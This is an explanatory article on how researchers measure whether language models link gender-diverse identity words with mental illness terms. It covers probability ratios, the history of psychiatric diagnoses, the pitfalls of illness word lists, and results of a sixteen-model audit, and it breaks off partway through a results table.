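# Pathologisation bias in language models: are illness words predicted more often after identity descriptors?

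## What does it mean for a language model to pathologise a group?

Pathologisation means treating a trait or identity as an illness, or as a sign of one, without clinical grounds. A language model has a pathologisation bias if it gives illness words, especially the names of mental disorders, a higher probability after descriptions of a particular group than after descriptions of other people. Researchers test for this with unfinished sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has ...". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "a", "been", "two", "anxiety" and "diabetes". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), an Oxford-led audit, tested sixteen models with this sentence and found a lean towards mental illness after words for transgender and gender-diverse people.

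### How a model arrives at a probability

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many illness terms run over several tokens. The probability of the whole term is then a product: the probability of its first token after the sentence, times the probability of the second token once the first is in place, and so on. For a term made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, following a context c:

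P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Multiplying many small probabilities gives numbers that are awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Suppose a model splits "post-traumatic stress" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.002, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn. The probability of the whole term is their product, 0.0009, and its natural logarithm is about −7.0.

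Hafner and colleagues point out that these numbers are deterministic. The same model gives the same sentence the same probabilities every time, so a small difference between two sentences doesn't come from random sampling, though it may still come from incidental details of the wording. If the probability of "post-traumatic stress" doubled from 0.0009 to 0.0018, almost nobody who typed the sentence into a chatbot would see the term appear. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a low temperature, users mostly see the most likely continuation. At higher temperatures, and over millions of conversations, rarer continuations also appear.

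The probabilities come from the model's training text. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) gives examples of such text: a health website's remark that women are more likely to experience chronic pain, a feminist blog, a men's-rights thread on Reddit, and celebrity gossip. Training raises the probability of whatever tended to come next in this material. It does not distinguish a sound medical generalisation from a slur, or from a subject that people just write about a lot, so a raised probability for "depression" could come from any of these.

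A masked model, such as RoBERTa, learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Researchers can give both kinds the same test if the illness word comes at the end of the sentence, which is why the sentence about the nonbinary person stops where that word would go.

The other distinction is between base models and chat models. A base model has had only this first round of training, in which it learned to predict text, and it will complete almost any sentence. Developers turn it into a chat model, the kind most people use, by training it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Hafner writes that early language models answered the question "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, whereas modern ones decline to answer it. Such a refusal is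 a change in a chat model's output, and the underlying word probabilities may or may not have changed with it.

### How identities entered the diagnostic manuals and left them

Suess Schwend (2020), in *Trans health care from a depathologization and human rights perspective*, describes pathologisation as conceiving of people, or of their bodies and habits, as "mentally disordered, ill, abnormal, or malformed". Philosophers of medicine often use the word more neutrally. Prince (2026), in *How to deal with controversies in the evaluation of medicalization*, separates pathologisation, which is defining or diagnosing something as a disease, from medical intervention. A doctor who diagnoses a cold pathologises it, usually without prescribing anything, while a doctor who prescribes the contraceptive pill intervenes on someone whom nobody considers ill. There is nothing wrong with pathologising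 a cold in this neutral sense, but the word becomes a criticism when the clinical grounds are missing, as they have been at times in the history of psychiatry.

The best-documented example of pathologisation is homosexuality. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) listed it as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The second edition, in 1968, classified it as a "sexual deviation". According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), the clinical case for calling homosexuality an illness rested largely on patients who had come for treatment, and some theorists drew on studies of prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists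 mostly ignored such research until gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

The American Psychiatric Association then had to decide what a mental disorder is. Robert Spitzer, who chaired the subcommittee, reviewed the other conditions in the manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or general impairment in functioning, but that homosexuality did not. In December 1973 the trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the manual, and at their meeting of 14–15 December they approved the *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights*, which Spitzer had prepared. Psychoanalysts who objected forced a referendum of the membership, and 58% of some 10,000 voters upheld the trustees' decision.

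The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM II (6th Printing Change)* (1973) replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a category for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. According to Drescher, this legitimised conversion therapy, the attempt to make gay people heterosexual. The third edition, in 1980, kept a version of the category, called "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race should count as mentally ill too. According to the American Psychiatric Association Foundation, the last mention of homosexuality disappeared with the revised third edition in 1987. The World Health Organization (WHO) removed homosexuality from its own manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), in 1990.

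Diagnoses related to gender identity changed later and over a longer period. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gender Dysphoria Diagnosis* lists no such diagnosis in the manual's first two editions, then "transsexualism" in 1980, "gender identity disorder" in 1994, and "gender dysphoria" in DSM-5 in 2013. With the last change, the APA moved the diagnosis from the identity to the distress that some transgender people feel. An adult or adolescent must show a marked incongruence between experienced and assigned gender for at least six months, with at least two of six listed signs, and the condition must be associated with clinically significant distress or impairment. The APA also wrote that "gender non-conformity is not in itself a mental disorder".

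WHO went further by moving transgender diagnoses out of the chapter on mental and behavioural disorders, where ICD-10 had placed them. ICD-11, which the World Health Assembly approved on 25 May 2019 and which took effect in January 2022, lists "gender incongruence" in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. WHO/Europe's *transgender health in the context of ICD-11* gives the reasons: trans and gender-diverse identities are not conditions of mental ill health, classifying them as such can cause "enormous stigma", and keeping a code in the manual should protect access to care and insurance cover. The trans advocacy group GATE (2018) welcomed the move but objected to the claim that trans people escape stigma by leaving the mental health chapter. GATE said this claim takes the stigma of mental illness for granted and forgets the trans people who do have mental disorders.

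### The argument over keeping a diagnosis

DSM-5 still includes a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, and scholars disagree about whether any diagnosis should remain. As in 1973, the APA stopped classing the identity as a disorder but kept a category for distress about it. *What Is Gender Dysphoria?*, a critical review of the literature, disputes the common claim that the new name means being transgender is no longer pathologised. It points to criteria such as the wish to be treated as one's experienced gender and the conviction that one's feelings are typical of it, neither of which would be regarded as a symptom in a woman who isn't transgender.

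Suess Schwend locates the harm in procedure as much as in vocabulary. In many places, trans people must accept a psychiatric assessment before they can get hormones or surgery, and many countries require a diagnosis, or even sterilisation, before they will change a person's legal gender. Critics call this gatekeeping because the clinician decides whether the patient's account of themselves is good enough. Trans activists want patients to make an informed decision instead of undergoing the assessment, and they want public funding to continue. Kariyawasam and Rai (2023), in *Taking the Long Way Around*, also criticise defenders of transgender care, who often argue for it by pointing to suicides among young people who go without it. They call this argument a harmful ethical "shortcut" because it uses pathology to justify the care.

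Boskey and Galarneau (2023), in *Steering into the Curves*, share much of that critique but reject the remedy. They argue that insurers in the United States and many other countries pay for what is medically necessary, and that treatment doesn't count as necessary without a pathology, so removing the diagnosis would limit treatment to people who can afford it. They add that clinics working by informed consent still make a diagnosis, but through the medical provider instead of a mental health specialist. *Discrimination experiences of transgender individuals in healthcare* reports the same problem from interviews with German specialists in transgender care. Most of them said that being transgender is not an illness, but a significant number still thought the classification vital because health insurers would not pay otherwise.

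A smaller camp makes the opposite objection. In *Letter in response to "The gender affirming model of care ..."*, Amos (2026) disagrees with both the APA and the WHO, arguing that the newer diagnoses rely on patients' self-report without acceptable evidence of validity, that their creators had political goals, and that the diagnoses keep psychiatrists from studying a real pathology.

Critics and defenders of diagnosis disagree less than they seem to. The defenders' argument that diagnosis gives access to care depends on how insurers behave, and it would be much weaker wherever insurers paid without a psychiatric label. ICD-11 is roughly an attempt at that arrangement. Even the American Psychiatric Association, which calls its own diagnosis a "double-edged sword", names a medical or endocrine category as the ultimate goal.

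This complicates the testing of models. A higher probability for "gender dysphoria" after "transgender" may reflect little more than the contents of the DSM, since the diagnosis applies only to people whose gender differs from the one assigned to them. That doesn't explain a higher probability for "schizophrenia". The APA acknowledges that clinicians used to diagnose transgender patients with psychotic and mood disorders disproportionately often, to explain their gender variance. This is the other form of pathologisation, in which the identity is treated as a sign of some further illness. However, WHO/Europe reports that transgender people do face a higher risk of mental ill health, which it links to transphobia, discrimination and violence, so some association with words like "depression" could have a factual basis.

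### Associations, statements and decisions

A language model might assign a higher probability to "anxiety" after the word "nonbinary". It might state, in answer to a question, that nonbinary people are mentally unwell. Or it might advise a nonbinary patient with chest pain to see a psychiatrist when it would have sent a man with the same pain for a heart test. These behaviours are easily confused, but testing for the association requires word probabilities, testing for the statement requires generated text, and testing for the decision requires matched patient cases.

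*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what an utterance does, such as request, assert or insult, and the effects it has in the world. The paper defines a demeaning statement as one that disempowers a group by marking it as different, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". A stereotyping statement also presents some trait as the mark of a genuine member, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". A sentence that ties a group to mental illness could be either. Corvi and colleagues locate the harm in an effect of the output, which is that it further cements a social hierarchy. This can happen as soon as the model produces the text. A probability that never shapes any output therefore seems to do no harm of this sort, although it is still a reason to expect some.

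Fairness researchers distinguish representational harm from allocational harm, terms that Barocas and colleagues introduced in 2017. Representational harm concerns how a system depicts a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of a search engine that returns more pictures of men than of women for "doctor". Allocational harm concerns what a group receives. The usual examples are jobs, loans and housing, but in medicine it could be a scan, a referral or a prescription. A model that calls nonbinary people disordered does representational harm, and it also does allocational harm if a nonbinary patient misses a heart test because of its advice. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often "upstream" of allocational harm, and as damaging in its own right.

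Whether such a shift in word probabilities has further consequences is an empirical question. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a model that links gender nonconformity with mental illness may be more likely to attribute a physical complaint to a psychological cause, an error clinicians call diagnostic overshadowing. Their experiment did not test this, because it measured only word probabilities in short sentences. A real medical query contains symptoms, age and history, any of which may outweigh the effect of a single identity word, and a chat model's further training may also change that effect. Conversely, a model could show no shift on "The person who is nonbinary has ..." and still wrongly refer a nonbinary patient with chest pain to a psychiatrist.

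## How is the link between an identity word and an illness word measured?

A model's probability for "depression" after "The person who is nonbinary has" is weak evidence of a link by itself. Depression is a common word for a common illness, and the model might give it the same probability after a description of anybody. Researchers therefore compare this probability with that of the same word after a different description, then check whether the probabilities of other illness words change in the same way. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the illness words.

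### From a sentence to a log probability ratio

Hafner and colleagues used a single template, "The person who is ... has", and seven identity descriptors: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", an Indigenous North American term. For one descriptor and one illness term, the procedure has four steps:

1. Insert the descriptor g into the template, which gives a context such as "The person who is nonbinary has".
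2. Read the probability that the model assigns to the illness term i directly after this context. If the term spans several tokens, add up their log probabilities.
3. Do the same with the reference descriptor g′, which is "a man" in this study.
4. Subtract the log probability for the reference descriptor from the log probability for g.

The result is the log probability ratio, or LPR:

LPR(g, i) = log P(i | g) − log P(i | g′)

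A log ratio of zero means that the descriptor does not change the term's probability. With natural logarithms, +0.69 is a doubling of the probability, −0.69 a halving, and +2.30 a tenfold rise. The ratio compares each term only with itself, so it controls for how common the term is in general. "Dracunculiasis", a rare disease caused by a parasitic worm, has a much lower probability than "depression" in nearly any sentence, but its ratio can be just as large. Comparing six descriptors with "a man" for each of 110 illness terms gives 660 ratios per model.

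The design comes from a study of dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues, who call it matched guise probing. The formula is older and appears in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019), which defines a word's bias score as the log of the ratio between its probability near female words and its probability near male words. Researchers calculate the score by counting words in a text, for instance by looking for gendered words within five to fifteen words on either side of the word being scored. They can therefore compare scores from the training text with scores from text the model has written to see whether the model exaggerates the pattern it learned.

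A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how the ratio behaves:

| Illness term | Probability after "nonbinary" | Probability after "a man" | Log probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| depression | 0.004 | 0.001 | +1.39 |
| pneumonia | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.69 |

In the invented model, depression is four times as probable after "nonbinary" as after "a man", and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Pneumonia is half as probable, and the logarithm of one half is −0.69. The difference between the two logarithms is 2.08, which measures how much the probability of depression relative to pneumonia changes between the two contexts. Depression is 2.5 times as probable as pneumonia after "a man" and 20 times as probable after "nonbinary". This is an eightfold increase, and the logarithm of 8 is 2.08.

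All these values depend on the reference descriptor. If "a woman" had a gap of 0.50 over "a man" in the same model, the gap for "nonbinary" measured against "a woman" would shrink to 1.58. A large gap over "a man" could therefore reflect something unusual about the phrase "a man" as much as about "nonbinary".

### Why the test includes physical illnesses

Suppose a descriptor triples the probability of every illness word, so that "depression" rises from 0.001 to 0.003 and "pneumonia" from 0.0004 to 0.0012. Both log ratios are +1.10, so the gap between them is zero. A researcher who had tested only "depression" would report an association with mental illness.

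A uniform rise like this could easily have a mundane cause. A sentence that begins "The person who is a man has" can continue in many ways, such as with a wife, a beard or a job. If the word "genderfluid" appears mostly in health surveys and medical leaflets, a model will assign higher probabilities to health-related words after it, whether they concern mental or physical health. The comparison set is meant to detect this by showing whether the shift is specific to mental illness or applies to illness words in general.

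For each model and descriptor, Hafner and colleagues compare the ratios of all their mental terms with the ratios of all their physical terms, rather than computing the gap for single pairs of illnesses. They use a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether a term from one group tends to rank above a term from the other.

The comparison set can also hide one kind of bias. A model that triples the probability of every illness word after "genderfluid" arguably does pathologise genderfluid people, because it links them with illness in general, but the gap will not show it. Detecting this would take a third set of completions unrelated to illness, such as "a dog" or "two sisters". Hafner and colleagues' illness test has no such set, although their separate test of how models link gender words to sex characteristics did include a baseline of 47 random nouns, among them "windscreen" and "courthouse".

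A gap can also arise because physical illnesses become less probable. If depression were equally probable after both descriptors and pneumonia fell to an eighth of its probability, the gap would again be 2.08, even though the model had not linked the group more strongly to depression. Hafner and colleagues note that physical illnesses did become less probable after "transgender" in Mixtral, one of their largest models. Readers therefore need both sets of ratios, as well as the difference between them.

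### Terms that span several tokens

Because log probabilities are summed, the log ratio for a long term is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, which shows where in the term the shift arises. Often it will be at the start. After "post-traumatic", for example, "stress" is nearly certain whoever the sentence is about, so it adds almost nothing to the log ratio. Terms with the same opening, such as "dissociative identity" and "dissociative amnesia", will therefore tend to shift by similar amounts, and a list that includes both counts much of the same shift twice.

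The plain sum is also slightly wrong for many models. The tokens of GPT-type models mark where a word begins but not where it ends. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) explains that multiplying the token probabilities therefore gives the chance that the text continues with these letters, whether or not the word stops there. The product for "cancer" may include texts that continue to "cancerous". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one, because the probability of a longer word is also counted towards a shorter word that starts with the same token.

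Pimentel and Meister correct the error by multiplying the product by the probability that a new word begins after the term, and dividing it by the probability that a new word begins after the context. When they applied this correction to two earlier linguistic analyses, the measured quantities changed significantly, but the conclusions did not. The effect on a log probability ratio is probably small. The factor for the context is the same for every illness term, so it cancels when mental and physical terms are compared. The factor for the end of the term matters only if the probability that the term is finished differs between "nonbinary" and "a man", which seems unlikely for most illness names.

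The usual way to score a word with a masked model is to hide one token at a time and leave the others visible. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows that this inflates the scores of words split into several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". With the last two pieces visible, "so" is easy to predict, and the whole word gets an inflated score even where it makes little sense. The inflation is worst for rare words, since tokenizers split them into more pieces. Kauf and Ivanova's remedy is to hide the remaining pieces of the word along with the one the model is predicting.

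For illness terms, the usual method would also shrink the ratio. A model given most of "trichotillomania" (compulsive hair-pulling) can predict the missing piece without using "nonbinary" or "a man". The identity descriptor would then seem to make no difference, whatever association the model had learned. Two of the sixteen models in the Oxford-led audit are RoBERTa models, and their scores for long terms depend on which pieces the researchers hid.

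### Two directions of testing

Researchers can also test the link in reverse, by naming an illness and having the model predict the person. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) hid the subject of sentences such as "... has schizophrenia" and "... takes medication for anxiety". Four of their 17 templates were about having a diagnosis, six about looking for treatment and seven about receiving it.

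The model fills the blank with a range of words. Lin and colleagues counted a word as female or male if it was a gendered pronoun, one of 66 gendered nouns such as "mother" and "father", or a common first name whose gender is unambiguous. They added up the probabilities above 0.01 for female words and for male words, and subtracted the male total from the female total. Then they repeated the test with physical illnesses and compared the two differences.

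Hafner and colleagues measure P(illness | identity), and Lin and colleagues measure P(gender | illness). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(g | i) = P(i | g) × P(g) / P(i)

Write the same equation for the reference descriptor g′, divide one by the other, and P(i) cancels. In logarithms:

log P(g | i) − log P(g′ | i) = LPR(g, i) + log P(g) − log P(g′)

The two directions give different results because some identity words are more common than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's overall probability is 0.1 for "a man" and 0.0001 for "nonbinary". The last two terms then come to −6.91. For depression, the log probability ratio in the worked example was +1.39, so the total is −5.52. After "The person who has depression is", the model would therefore still give "a man" 250 times the probability of "nonbinary". The same set of associations can thus make the model seem to link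 depression with nonbinary people in one direction and with men in the other.

There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Divide by the identity word's prior probability.** *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations (2019)* does this with "he is a programmer". It hides "programmer" as well, takes the probability of "he" in what remains, and divides the original probability by it. By Bayes' rule, P(g | i) / P(g) equals P(i | g) / P(i), so comparing the corrected scores of two identity words gives the log probability ratio back.
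- **Score the rest of the sentence.** The benchmark CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences that differ only in who they are about, such as "John" and "Shaniqua". According to *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), its creators chose to score the shared words given the name, because they believed that this avoids distortion from names that are frequent in the training data.
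- **Use a comparison set.** When one subtracts the equation for pneumonia from the equation for depression, the terms for the identity words vanish, and the gap is 2.08 in both directions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, applied the first method to a model trained on hospital notes, with templates in clinical shorthand such as "this is a 45 yo [GEND] with a hx of schizophrenia". The method works for men and women, whose words are common, but is less suited to rare identity words. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) tried a similar correction and abandoned it, partly because models estimate very low probabilities badly. Dividing by a tiny, inaccurate number produced huge scores that outweighed all the others. A word like "genderqueer" would be exposed to the same error.

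Even without any division, rare identity words make scores hard to interpret. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a study of bias in Dutch models, found cases where a model strongly preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype. This preference could reflect a difference in frequency between the identity terms rather than fairness.

The third method works only with logarithms, but Lin and colleagues subtract plain probabilities. For example, a model might always give female subjects twice the probability of male ones, but predict fewer gendered words in sentences about physical illness. Women might get 0.40 and men 0.20 in the mental illness sentences, and 0.20 and 0.10 in the physical illness ones. The differences of 0.20 and 0.10 would look like a special link between women and mental illness, although the ratio is the same. The choice of measure doesn't seem to change the conclusion in this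 study, because RoBERTa's average female total was about 1.7 times the male total for mental conditions and 1.2 times for physical ones.

The cut-off of 0.01 also makes this direction better suited to common identities. "Nonbinary" would rarely reach a probability of one in a hundred as the subject of a sentence, so its total would nearly always be zero. Lin and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to women and men for a different reason, the lack of reliable word lists for nonbinary and transgender people.

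Each direction has advantages. Predicting the identity word from the illness word allows more natural sentences, because it avoids phrases like "The person who is a man", and it shows who the model predicts a patient to be. Predicting the illness word from the identity word, P(illness | identity), is closer to the error of a clinician who pathologises someone, because the clinician also starts from the person and arrives at the illness. It also works for identity words that the model would almost never produce on its own.

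Bayes' rule connects the two measurements exactly only if both come from a single consistent set of probabilities, and a language model's probabilities may not be consistent in this way. The sentences "She has depression" and "The person who is a woman has depression" also differ in wording, not only in the direction of prediction.

### The illness lists

The 40 mental terms in Hafner and colleagues' list come from conditions recognised by the American Psychological Association, not the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM. They range from "depression" and "anxiety" to "kleptomania", "pyromania" and "intermittent explosive disorder". The 70 physical terms come from the Global Burden of Disease Study 2021, which estimates how much death and disability each disease causes worldwide. They include "cancer", "stroke" and "diabetes", but also "itchy skin", "bedsores" and "ebola".

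Lin and colleagues used short lists of 11 mental conditions and 11 general conditions. The mental conditions are the most common ones according to MedlinePlus, a US government health website: depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety, panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, anorexia, bulimia, psychosis, borderline personality disorder and schizophrenia. The general conditions come from a study of chronic disease in the United States: cancer, diabetes, stroke, Alzheimer's disease, injuries, influenza, pneumonia, septicemia, heart disease, kidney disease and respiratory disease.

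| | Hafner and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability measured | illness, given identity | gender, given illness |
| Identities | seven descriptors | female and male words |
| Templates | 1 | 17 |
| Mental terms | 40 | 11 |
| Physical terms | 70 | 11 |
| Comparison | log probability ratio | difference in probability |

A long list of illness words covers more of medicine, and its average depends less on any single term. Lin and colleagues' short list of common mental conditions avoids obscure words, but each term counts for an eleventh of the average. Two of the terms, anorexia and bulimia, are eating disorders that people commonly associate with young women. If these two produced much of the preference for female subjects, the average would not show it, and Lin and colleagues did not compare individual diagnoses.

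Their comparison set has a further weakness. They put the physical illnesses into the same 17 templates, six of which mention a therapist, a psychiatrist or therapy. This produces sentences such as one about someone who "sees a psychiatrist for septicemia". Few sentences like that appear in a model's training data, so its predictions for them may be poor evidence of how it links gender with physical illness. The four diagnosis templates, such as "... suffers from", fit both lists of illnesses equally well and give a cleaner comparison.

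### How the sorting could move the result

Several terms in the longer list could have gone into the other group. Hafner and colleagues count alcoholism as physical, though the DSM includes alcohol use disorder. They also count HIV and AIDS as physical, which is medically correct, but these conditions carry a stigma tied to sexuality and gender that pneumonia does not. Zhang and colleagues, working with hospital notes, instead grouped addiction with mental health and gave HIV its own category because homophobia and racism have affected its treatment.

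If a model associates transgender people with HIV because of that stigma, the physical average rises, the gap shrinks, and the test understates pathologisation. Hafner and colleagues' figures show some sign of this, with "aids" among the three most raised terms for four of the six descriptors in the smallest Llama model. But the published list is in lower case, and if the test sentences were too, its scores may partly reflect the ordinary word, as in "hearing aids".

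The mental list includes autism, ADHD, learning disability and intellectual disability. The DSM covers these developmental conditions, but many people wouldn't call them mental illnesses. The list also includes narcolepsy, a neurological sleep disorder, although epilepsy and Parkinson's disease are in the physical list. It includes delirium too, which is usually a sign of a physical illness such as an infection. If text about gender diversity often mentions autism, autism's ratio will be high and will widen the gap. In the largest Llama model, "autism" is among the three terms whose probability rises most after "nonbinary" and "genderqueer".

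Sorting the debatable terms differently could change the size of a gap between the mental and physical averages, but it would probably not create or remove a large one. Suppose that seven debatable mental terms (the four developmental conditions, narcolepsy, insomnia and delirium) each had a ratio of +3 and the other 33 mental terms had a ratio of +1. The mental average would be 1.35 with the seven terms and 1.00 without them. Suppose instead that all 40 mental terms had ratios of +1, while on the physical list alcoholism, HIV and AIDS had ratios of +3 and the other 67 terms had ratios of zero. Moving the three terms to the mental list would widen the gap from 0.87 to 1.14. These invented cases are fairly extreme, and a rank-based test reacts less to extreme values than an average does.

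The makeup of the physical list may matter more. It includes dracunculiasis, bilharzia, Hansen's disease (leprosy), malaria, ebola and zika, which are all found mostly in tropical countries. English text that uses "genderqueer" is probably mostly about people who live elsewhere. A model could therefore give tropical diseases a lower probability after "genderqueer" because of where the person is likely to live. That would lower the physical average and widen the gap even if the model did not link "genderqueer" to mental illness. Five of the 70 terms concern parasites, or worms in particular, which gives this one topic disproportionate weight. Hafner and colleagues describe Mixtral's lower probability of parasitic worm infections after transgender and gender-diverse descriptors as spurious.

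The list also puts these diseases next to brief or trivial conditions (colds, headaches and acne), while nearly all the mental terms name lasting ones. Starting a sentence with a person's identity may raise the probability a model gives to words for other lasting traits, which would favor "autism" over "fever" or "diarrhea". If that effect is stronger for "nonbinary" than for "a man", it will also look like a link between "nonbinary" and mental illness.

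The most awkward choice Hafner and colleagues made was to leave out "gender dysphoria" but include "body dysmorphia", a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Leaving out "gender dysphoria" is sensible in one respect, since a raised probability after "transgender" might only reflect the DSM's definition. But the two names look alike, people mix them up, and both conditions involve distress about the body. "Body dysmorphia" appears eight times among the three most raised terms in the audit's main figure. Hafner and colleagues conclude that models have learned to associate this diagnosis with trans and gender-diverse identities. The models may instead have learned to associate those identities with gender dysphoria, with some of that association carrying over to a similar phrase.

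Resembling "dysphoria" doesn't guarantee that a term becomes more likely after "transgender". "Dysthymia", an older name for persistent mild depression, also starts with "dys", yet it is among the three least raised terms after "transgender" in two of the Llama models. The word "transgender" might well raise the probability of "dys" but also the probability that "phoria" follows it, which would make "thymia" less likely to follow than before.

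"Dissociative identity" may also rank high partly because of its wording. The list drops "disorder" from the full name, so the term ends in "identity", a word that often follows "gender". It is among the three most raised terms for the largest GPT-2 model after both "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". But "dissociative amnesia", which doesn't contain "identity", also ranks near the top for the smallest GPT-2 model after "nonbinary", so the overlap in wording can't be the whole explanation. The simplest check would be to calculate the gap with and without "dissociative identity" and "gender dysphoria", and to report "gender dysphoria" separately.

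### What a matched list would look like

A better comparison set would pair each mental term with a physical term that resembles it in everything except the kind of illness. The pairs below all come from Hafner and colleagues' own lists. They are matched by eye, as an illustration:

| Mental term | Physical term | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| depression | diabetes | one everyday word, a lasting condition |
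| insomnia | asthma | one short medical word in everyday use |
| panic disorder | heart disease | two words, the second of them generic |
| trichotillomania | neuroblastoma | one long technical word |

The two lists of terms should first be matched for frequency. The log probability ratio corrects for a term's overall frequency, but not for the noise in a model's estimates for words it has rarely seen. Rare terms such as "trichotillomania" and "dracunculiasis" repeatedly appear at the extremes of Hafner and colleagues' rankings, as one would expect if their ratios were unstable. If one list has more rare terms than the other, the two distributions may differ in shape for that reason alone.

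*Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)*, a study of the inner workings of language models, shows how to match words properly. It uses the Pythia models, whose training text of about 300 billion tokens is public. The researchers counted every token in that text and built sets of words with controlled frequencies, which they could also match for length in characters. Illness names would also need counts of whole phrases, because "panic" and "disorder" are each far more common than "panic disorder".

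Researchers can't count exactly how often a word appears in undisclosed training data, such as Mistral's. Kauf and Ivanova estimated word frequency from Google's collection of scanned books, and they also scored words in neutral sentences such as "My word is". A study of illness terms could do the same with "The person has" and match terms on the model's own probabilities. It would have to repeat the matching for each model. "Coronavirus" is a common word today, but GPT-2's training data ends in 2017, when mostly specialists used it. This makes the word's low ranking after transgender and gender-diverse descriptors in GPT-2 hard to interpret.

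Each extra token adds another chance of a scoring error, particularly in masked models. The number of tokens is a better guide to this risk than the number of letters, and it varies between models.

Register, the difference between everyday and technical language, is harder to count and possibly more important. Many of the mental terms are formal diagnoses, such as "somatic symptom disorder" and "excoriation". The physical list often uses plain paraphrases, such as "brain inflammation" for encephalitis and "skin inflammation" for dermatitis. "Genderqueer" is itself a more specialised word than "a man". If it makes academic or clinical prose more probable, formal diagnoses will also become more probable and plain phrases less so. A gap between mental and physical terms would then appear even if the model had no particular association between being genderqueer and mental illness. Comparing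 formal mental terms with formal physical terms, and plain with plain, would remove this explanation.

A word's score also depends on how many alternatives it has, as Kauf and Ivanova point out with the example of "computer" and "laptop". The physical list contains both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", two names for the same condition. A model divides its probability between them, and a descriptor that makes the prose more formal could raise one and lower the other. Adding the probabilities of all the common names for a condition before taking the logarithm would fix this.

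Researchers might also match illness words by how stigmatised they are. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations (2026)*, which tests chat models with word associations, balances its word lists by sentiment. Half of its 30 emotion words are pleasant, such as "joy", and half are unpleasant, such as "shame". Illness names can't be balanced by sentiment, since hardly any are pleasant, but some are far more stigmatised than others. Researchers could pair each mental illness with a physical illness that carries similar stigma, such as schizophrenia with HIV and insomnia with asthma. This could help them distinguish a link with mental illness from a link with anything stigmatised.

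No list can match on everything, and strict matching would leave far fewer than 110 terms. Debatable conditions such as autism, alcoholism and HIV could go into a third group, much as Zhang and colleagues separated their topics. If the remaining pairs still showed a gap, that would be stronger evidence of a specific link with mental illness than the same gap between two lists that differ in rarity, geography and style.

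## What have the probing studies found?

In most of the sixteen models that Hafner and colleagues tested, words for transgender and gender-diverse people make mental illness terms more likely relative to physical illness terms. The pattern is weak in the T5 model family and absent from the smaller of two RoBERTa models. The results for women are more mixed. Some models link mental illness with women more than with men, others don't, and two models trained on hospital notes mostly favour male words whatever the illness.

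### The audit of sixteen models

Hafner and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, four of Llama 3 and two models from the French company Mistral. T5 is a Google model that processes the start of a sentence with one network and generates the continuation with another. All sixteen models are open, so anyone can download them and repeat the test. The smallest has 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the largest has 70 billion. GPT-2's training data ends in 2017, RoBERTa's and T5's around 2019, and the Llama and Mistral models' around 2023.

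Testing six descriptors against "a man" in sixteen models gave 96 comparisons between mental and physical terms. The paper's figures mark 61 of these as statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about five. In RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and the Mistral models, 35 of the 37 significant gaps reach the strictest level marked, p < 0.001, but most of the nine significant gaps in T5 do not.

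| Model | Parameters | Descriptors with a significant gap (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 6 |
| T5 Small | 60 million | 1 |
| T5 Base | 223 million | 1 |
| T5 Large | 738 million | 4 |
| T5 3B | 2.9 billion | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | 4 |
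| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 5 |
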